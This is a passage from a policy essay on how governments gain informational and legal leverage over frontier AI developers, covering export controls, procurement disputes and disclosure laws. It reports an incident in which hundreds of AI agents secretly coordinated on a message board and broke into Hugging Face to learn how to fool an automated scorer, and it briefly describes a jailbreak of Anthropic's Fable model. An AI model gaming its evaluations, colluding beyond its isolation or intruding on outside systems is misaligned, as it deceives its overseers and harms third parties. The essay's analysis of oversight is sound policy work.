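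Two METR employees and a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a separate analysis the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spoke with nine of its researchers, and analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

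The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had said that the agents hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of them had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. A company that believed the July explanation might just hide the answers better, which would do little to stop agents from trying to trick the scorer.

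OpenAI limited what the team could investigate. Their agreement covered seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for. It excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well the company's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The team could not run the prototype, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. OpenAI also supplied the transcripts, starting with about 285 found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set of nearly 1,200, and the team significantly revised its report. Outsiders with only the first batch would have understood the incident less well.

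Posting every transcript online would not have given everyone equal knowledge either. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need 22 years to finish them all. The team used about $400,000 in free computing credits and had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. A government agency could pay for work like this, but few newspapers, courts or legislative committees could.

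In this case, though, state governments may have had no advantage to lose. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident laws in California, New York and Illinois may not have covered the intrusion, since it injured nobody and may not have met the laws' test for deception by a model. An official with only the short mandatory report would have known less than anyone who had read the two August publications. Federal officials may have learned more through other channels.

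### What Anthropic's public risk report left out

In August, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of its own models, and kept a fuller version for internal use. METR reviewers read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

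Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

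Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring, which is more serious than missing some detail. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they described, whereas the examples left out of Anthropic's public report had changed what the reviewers believed.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted parts of it, but it did neither, so the public has the reviewers' verdict, though not their examples. The verdict weakens a threat to reveal that the monitoring has problems, but it does not settle whether those problems are bad enough to justify delaying a release. An agency with the internal version could argue that they are, and outsiders could not tell whether it was right.

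Anthropic withheld more from a later METR study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that its models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

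Anthropic's August report also covered this speed-up. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares its public and private versions. The public version put the gain from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The numbers barely differ, but the public wording conveyed more confidence than the company had. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

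METR, which saw the redacted material, reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it. An official who read it all would probably have been just as unsure, but could more easily sound certain in a negotiation when hardly anyone else could check.

Voluntary disclosure has declined by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, though this may be partly because the questions and the list of companies changed. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their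 models after release. A company also earns points for disclosing a fact whether or not readers can check it, so even a high score would not have revealed a problem like the one in Anthropic's report.

### Results that a government produces itself

A disclosure law cannot make developers publish their scores on the classified federal cyber benchmark if officials have not shared those scores with them. Even if officials did share a score, classification could still stop the company from publishing it.

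A government can give several developers' unreleased models the same test, while each developer normally has access only to its own. If one company's model scores 80 on the benchmark and a rival's scores 60, the comparison is probably more useful to officials than either score. An official could tell the first company that its model is much more dangerous than its rival's and ask for a delay, and the company could not check the claim. Publishing the scores would end this advantage, but only the government could publish them.

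A disclosure law can cover some findings from government tests if the testers share them with the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave American and British government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. A law could require developers to summarize such findings after fixing the problems. Without a summary, outsiders could test only the released, repaired version and could not learn how weak the earlier one had been.

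Lawsuits over public records have so far sought the rules of the federal review, not its results. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the text of the voluntary framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and states that it does not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds. If the group won everything it requested, outsiders would learn how the review works but would not see any scores. The group also argues that evaluators responding to the Hugging Face incident cannot know whether the federal review tests for that kind of failure. This is a plaintiff's argument, but it is hard to see how they could know while the text is secret.

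Congress could require agencies to publish their scores after a fixed period, or to give them to a committee sooner. The Commerce Department's testing center published some of its evaluations until 2026, so publication is practical for at least some tests. But either requirement would take a law that binds agencies as well as developers.

### How long the government stays ahead

Protect Democracy alleges that leading developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months before the federal review began, and still are. If a developer releases a model every 60 days, publishes its transparency report on the day of release, and gives the government the full 30 days of early access, officials and the public have seen the same models for the first 30 days after each release. Officials then receive the next model, and for the remaining 30 days only they have seen the developer's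 newest finished model. The government is therefore ahead half the time.

| Variation on the example | Days in each 60 when the government has a newer model than the public | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days of government access, then general release | 30 | 50% |
| 30 days of government access, then 15 days for trusted partners | 45 | 75% |
| Only 10 days of government access, then general release | 10 | 17% |
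| Two such developers, with releases 30 days apart | 60 | 100% |

If officials use the full 30 days, 50% is the minimum, because any period for trusted partners is added to those 30 days. During the partners' 15 days, the government is no longer the only outsider with the model. If two developers release in alternate months, officials always have a model from one of them that the public has not seen. Requiring a report on the day of release does not change these figures, but it stops the developer from prolonging the officials' advantage by publishing late.

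Outsiders also need time to work out what a report means. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents used inside four developers, covered a period that ended on March 16 and came out 64 days later, on May 19. The misalignment review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report described. If a developer released a new model every 60 days, both would have come out after at least one newer release. Officials also need time to understand a model, and 30 days may not be enough for them either.

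The public can wait much longer to learn about incidents. California's emergency office hears of a reportable incident within 15 days, but it publishes an anonymized summary only once a year. If reports arrive evenly through the year, the public waits about six months on average, during which the developer in the example would release three models. If a report arrives just after a summary is published, the wait is almost a year. The office knows less about each incident than federal testers know about a model, since it may have only a short description. But its advantage over the public may never end, because the summary omits the company's name, the fact an official would most need to pressure that company.

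Voluntary disclosure was much faster after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and told the public on July 21, well within the 15 days California allows for incidents its law covers. But Hugging Face had already announced a breach on July 16, so OpenAI could not have expected the matter to stay secret for long. Outsiders are not in a position to announce a failure that affects only the developer.

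### Remedies

Publishing information about internal models earlier would do the most to fix the delay. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. The disclosures would include the models' scores on tests of AI research ability, how long the models work without human direction, and the share of changes to the developer's training systems that a human expert reviews. The developer could report the scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

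Suppose the developer in the example starts using each model internally 60 days before release and has 15 days to publish a summary. The public would learn the model's main scores 45 days before release, 15 days before the government got access. Officials would no longer have a head start on those scores, though they would still be the only outsiders who could try the model.

The benefit depends on who receives the information, and Charnock and colleagues would keep the more sensitive details from the public. Arnold and Llerena also want laws to concentrate on nonpublic models, and would give agencies power to investigate and to set detailed reporting rules. They favor sharing information with the public where appropriate, and point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, were invaluable in analyzing the Hugging Face breach. But if a legislature adopted only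 the confidential reporting, it would increase what governments alone know.

Independent reviewers are better suited to the evidence that documents leave out, because they can read what a company will not publish and tell the public what they conclude. METR's terms with Anthropic have improved. Anthropic could have blocked the October review completely. In the November study, it could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR researchers had also received access to internal systems much like an employee's. Reviewers already inside a company should be able to publish sooner, since they do not have to negotiate for every document.

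*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Wijk and colleagues give this objection some support. They stand by their findings on OpenAI, but acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A legal right of access would free reviewers from depending on an invitation, but it would not let them see a government's classified results unless it also bound the government.

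Researchers with access to the models could produce their own evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said independent investigators would need, among other things, to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Kokotajlo proposes monitored outside access to internal models, which would allow some of this work even without an incident to investigate.

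If outside researchers got each model on the same day as the government, officials would lose most of their head start. They could also test a doubtful official claim before the developer had to decide whether to delay a release. But the researchers could not repeat a classified test without knowing its tasks. If their results contradicted the government's, someone with clearance would have to compare the two tests before anyone else could tell which to believe.

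## Legal orders that need no secret

A government that can lawfully take a model off the market has leverage over its developer even if every fact about the model is public. In the earlier worked example, most of what the developer would concede came from the threat of an order, and publication did not remove that threat. How well the example fits real governments depends on what they can order and how much they have to explain their orders.

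### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and military uses. It normally publishes a rule listing which items need a license for which countries. BIS can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a license for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to China, often before issuing broader public restrictions.

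Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both depend on an official judgment about risk, and neither requires BIS to know anything that the public does not.

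BIS's letter has to tell the company which transactions need a license, but it can say very little about why. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses Anthropic's models would serve. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that, unlike license applications, these letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

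A company can apply for a license or sue. Suing is harder than it would be against most agencies, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge an agency's decision as unreasonable. The company can mainly argue only that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. If it ignores the letter in the meantime, it risks civil and criminal penalties.

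### The Defense Production Act and subpoenas

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to prioritize contracts needed for national defense. It also lets the government demand reports and records from industry. The president decides what national defense requires, though a company can argue in court that a demand goes beyond the statute. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

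President Joe Biden used the reporting power in an October 2023 executive order, which covered models above the computing threshold that California later adopted. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Will Need to Start Reporting Their Safety Tests* reports that developers had to give the Commerce Department their safety test results, although the tests had no common standard yet. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which ended the collection of test results. Rescinding the order did not repeal the statute Biden had relied on.

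A subpoena is a more ordinary way to get documents or testimony. Grand juries, congressional committees, state attorneys general and many federal agencies can issue one. An agency does not need evidence that a company has broken the law. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced an agency's demand if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the material is relevant. The agency must say what it wants but need not reveal what it already knows. A company can refuse and make the agency go to court, or ask a judge to narrow the demand. If the company claims a trade secret, it usually gets a confidentiality order, which keeps the material from the public but not from the agency.

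The Federal Trade Commission used a related power in January 2024 to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to report on their AI investments and partnerships.

These two powers mostly produce information, so they cannot postpone a release by themselves. But they limit what a disclosure law can achieve, because officials can use them to learn more than the law makes public. For example, an agency can demand the test transcripts that a disclosure law leaves private, and may then be the only outsider that has them. A law could prevent this only by requiring publication of whatever agencies collect, including material too dangerous to publish.

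### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies can inspect patent applications. If an agency head concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent commissioner must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An applicant who discloses it anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. The applicant can ask the Patent Office to rescind the order, appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation.

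Earlier publication is a defense here, because an applicant can argue that an order is futile when the information is already in print. But once an order is in place, it forbids publication that a disclosure law might require, and SB 53 lets developers redact whatever federal law obliges them to withhold. The power to issue these orders probably covers little of frontier AI, since it depends on a patent application and developers protect most of their methods as trade secrets.

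### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a series of increasingly strong powers over general-purpose models, which its AI Office exercises. The Office can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can request access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

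The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can impose a fine just because a company refuses a request or blocks an evaluation. The Commission must explain more to the company than BIS must, and the company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Commission must give the company the legal basis and purpose of each request, but it need not make them public.

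The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions into outside organizations. According to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent those requests because it considered the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. If it does, the companies faced compulsory requests despite their voluntary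 disclosure.

| Power | What triggers it | What officials must explain to the company | If the developer has already published the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | BIS sees a security risk in certain exports | Which transactions need a license | BIS can still send the letter |
| Defense Production Act report | The president invokes national defense | What to report | Officials can ask for more |
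| Agency subpoena | An authorized inquiry | What to produce | Officials can ask for more |
| Invention secrecy order | An agency head sees a danger in publishing a patent application | Little beyond the order itself | The applicant can seek rescission |
| EU request or evaluation | Checks on compliance or systemic risk | Legal basis and purpose | The AI Office can ask for more |
| EU restriction or recall | Non-compliance or serious systemic risk | The reasons for the measure | The Commission can still act |

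### How a jailbreak led to an export order

The strongest evidence about how such powers work on an AI developer comes from June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners that used it to defend computer systems.

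Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards and that the company promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call on another subject. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

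On June 12 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that nobody in government had previously described Fable as a national security threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and it would stay in force until BIS replaced it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline worldwide.

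Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center.

The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been urging emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic had later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration was also fighting Anthropic over its contract with the Pentagon, although David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied that this dispute was connected to the order.

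### Two accounts of the danger

Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model, and that the administration acted reluctantly. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level of capability, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter.

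On June 12, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On June 30, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, it added that Fable had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said at least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including one of Anthropic's smaller models and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot.

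The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's comparison covered what this jailbreak had released, while officials were worried about what the underlying model could do if someone found a better one. A small breach can warn of a larger one, but every developer's safeguards have some weaknesses, so this reasoning would justify withdrawing any very capable model. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public has only Anthropic's word for that, because CAISI had stopped publishing its findings.

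### The terms of relief

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by June 16. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that certain trusted partners could now use Mythos 5 because of "appropriate safeguards." The letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The controls on Fable stayed in place. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable, presumably because officials knew exactly who would be using it.

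Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), his letter referred to commitments by Anthropic and reserved Commerce's right to reimpose the license requirement.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work alongside government testers, and it would supply computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic would promptly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and show them its reports on threats before publication.

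Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so the order does not account for all of it. But several of the promises give officials more information that the public lacks, or give it to them sooner. In this case the government applied pressure by legal order and gained exclusive knowledge as part of the settlement.

The order may also affect companies that never receive one. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the June executive order's review process. Those tools give the government coercive power behind a nominally voluntary process, even over a developer that has published everything it knows.

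### Whether remote use of a model is an export

Commerce's legal position depended on treating remote use of a model as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a person who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the servers.

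BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud-based software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. A 2016 BIS rule added that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The House seems to have agreed that BIS lacked the power to control remote access, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to such access, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports.

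Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with enough work, yet the deemed-export rule excludes the version that a computer runs. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should lead to a different result.

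Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself qualify. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, which the two sides disputed. The military-intelligence provision also fit poorly, because it concerns particular countries and the order applied to Canadians as well as Russians.

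Rozenshtein nevertheless called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to undo.

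BIS issued a rule on remote access in November, but it concerns advanced chips in data centers that serve companies from China and other restricted countries. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule narrows the bureau's older position but does not entirely overturn it. The rule also deleted the export category for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is therefore still unclear whether BIS can control remote use of a model.

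An order can pressure a developer even if a court would eventually strike it down. Suppose a model earns $20 million a day and a court would need 60 days to overturn an order suspending it. A developer certain of winning would still lose $1.2 billion while it waited, so it might accept almost any terms that cost less. A quick temporary ruling in its favor would reduce the loss, but judges are often reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security at short notice.

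### What earlier publication could have changed

By the publication test, the June order depended very little on a secret about Anthropic. The finding came from Amazon, and Anthropic knew about it too. Anthropic says the software flaws were already known. Officials' main informational advantage over Anthropic was knowing that they were about to act, and a developer cannot publish a government's intentions.

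California's disclosure law would not have made the finding public either. Anthropic's transparency report was due by June 9, before the reported finding, and a jailbreak that injured nobody probably did not count as a critical safety incident. Even if it had, the incident report would have gone to the state confidentially.

A stricter law might have helped somewhat. Suppose it had required Anthropic to publish, at launch, a comparison of what Fable and several weaker models could do with their safeguards bypassed. Bessent's staff could have read it on June 11, and outside experts could have checked Amazon's finding against it within hours. If the comparison had supported Anthropic, officials would have found it harder to describe the jailbreak as uniquely dangerous, and they might have asked for a fix before sending a letter. But the comparison could also have confirmed their fears about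 the underlying model.

An agreed scale of jailbreak severity could also have made a difference. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If the scale had existed before June, a low score would have politically obliged officials to explain why they disagreed, but it would not have bound BIS.

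Publishing the facts did not quickly end the order, either. Anthropic posted its main rebuttal on the evening of June 12, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, including its legal basis, on June 16. The controls on Fable lasted another two weeks.

A developer can defeat an export control by publishing the model itself. The regulations exclude software that is already widely distributed, and the Harvard essay considers this a plausible defense even for Anthropic, whose customers could use Fable but not copy it. The defense would be stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download. Reddie notes that such models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. But disclosure laws require only reports about models. A developer that released Mythos's weights to escape BIS's controls would also give any attacker the capability that officials feared.

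The government's secrecy was what mattered in June. Outsiders still cannot check CAISI's assessment or the suspicion about China. Just Security suggests that Commerce could publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and how likely other models are to share it. Mayer Brown goes further and proposes that BIS publish a control with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Officials would then have less room to single out one company, and a developer could tell before release whether its model was likely to need a license.

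## Clearances, contracts and early access as leverage

A government can pressure a developer without ordering it to do anything, because it controls things the developer wants. It can let the company's staff read classified material, buy its models, and influence which customers get a new model first. Officials can withhold these favors even from a company that has published everything it knows.

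### Security clearances

A security clearance allows a person to see classified information that they need for their work. A company that wants classified contracts needs its own clearance. Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. A developer that lost its clearance and had to start again might wait as long. If it released a model every 60 days, as in the earlier example, it would release nine models in that time.

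A company denied a clearance would have little legal protection. The Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since mostly declined to review the merits of a denial. Mandatory disclosure would not remove the leverage officials have from controlling access to classified work, because they can withhold a clearance whatever the public knows.

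Clearances also determine who may know a fact, so they can restore the government's informational advantage that a disclosure law is meant to remove. Suppose the NSA decides that a model crosses the classified threshold in Order 14409, based partly on a secret test and partly on intelligence about a foreign hacking group. The developer then needs the government's permission to learn why its model was designated.

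Officials could tell the company nothing, and it would have to take their word. They could brief only its chief executive, who would know the result but could not ask uncleared engineers whether the test made sense. Or they could brief a few cleared engineers, who might find a flaw in the test but could not describe it to customers, journalists or most of their colleagues. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, so some of the people who know the model best may be ineligible.

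As with the classified benchmark scores, a disclosure law wouldn't help in any of these cases. The leverage is informational, since most of it would disappear if the test results were public, and officials can increase it by briefing one developer more fully than another.

According to the Northern District of California's summary of the case law, before an agency labels an organization a national security risk, it must notify the organization, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond in writing, unless the agency has an urgent reason to act first. This requirement does not cover classified evidence, so a company may see very little of a case that rests mainly on such evidence.

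### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about contract terms. The military had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or block a request.

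In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

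Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

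At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that he also told the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with the company. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

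The formal designation followed on March 3. It was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The next day he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic learned the reasons for the designation only after it sued on March 9. The government later filed the whole record on the court's public docket, so the reasons were not too sensitive to share. If Anthropic had seen the memo earlier, it could have replied that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. The government later dropped the claim that the company could interfere during an operation, and relied instead on the risk that it might tamper with a future model before delivery.

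### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and explain this to Congress. The other is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the written determination in that case on March 19, sixteen days after it was dated.

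Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order, the contractor ban and the section 3252 designation on March 26, and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage and does not apply to a company that openly refuses a contract term. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

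The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of the 2018 act. On April 8 it declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the act or the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

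| Government action | Legal basis | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic | No specific procurement statute | Lin held it retaliatory and barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Lin held it unlawful |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Section 3252 | Lin held it unlawful |
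| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Section 4713 | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

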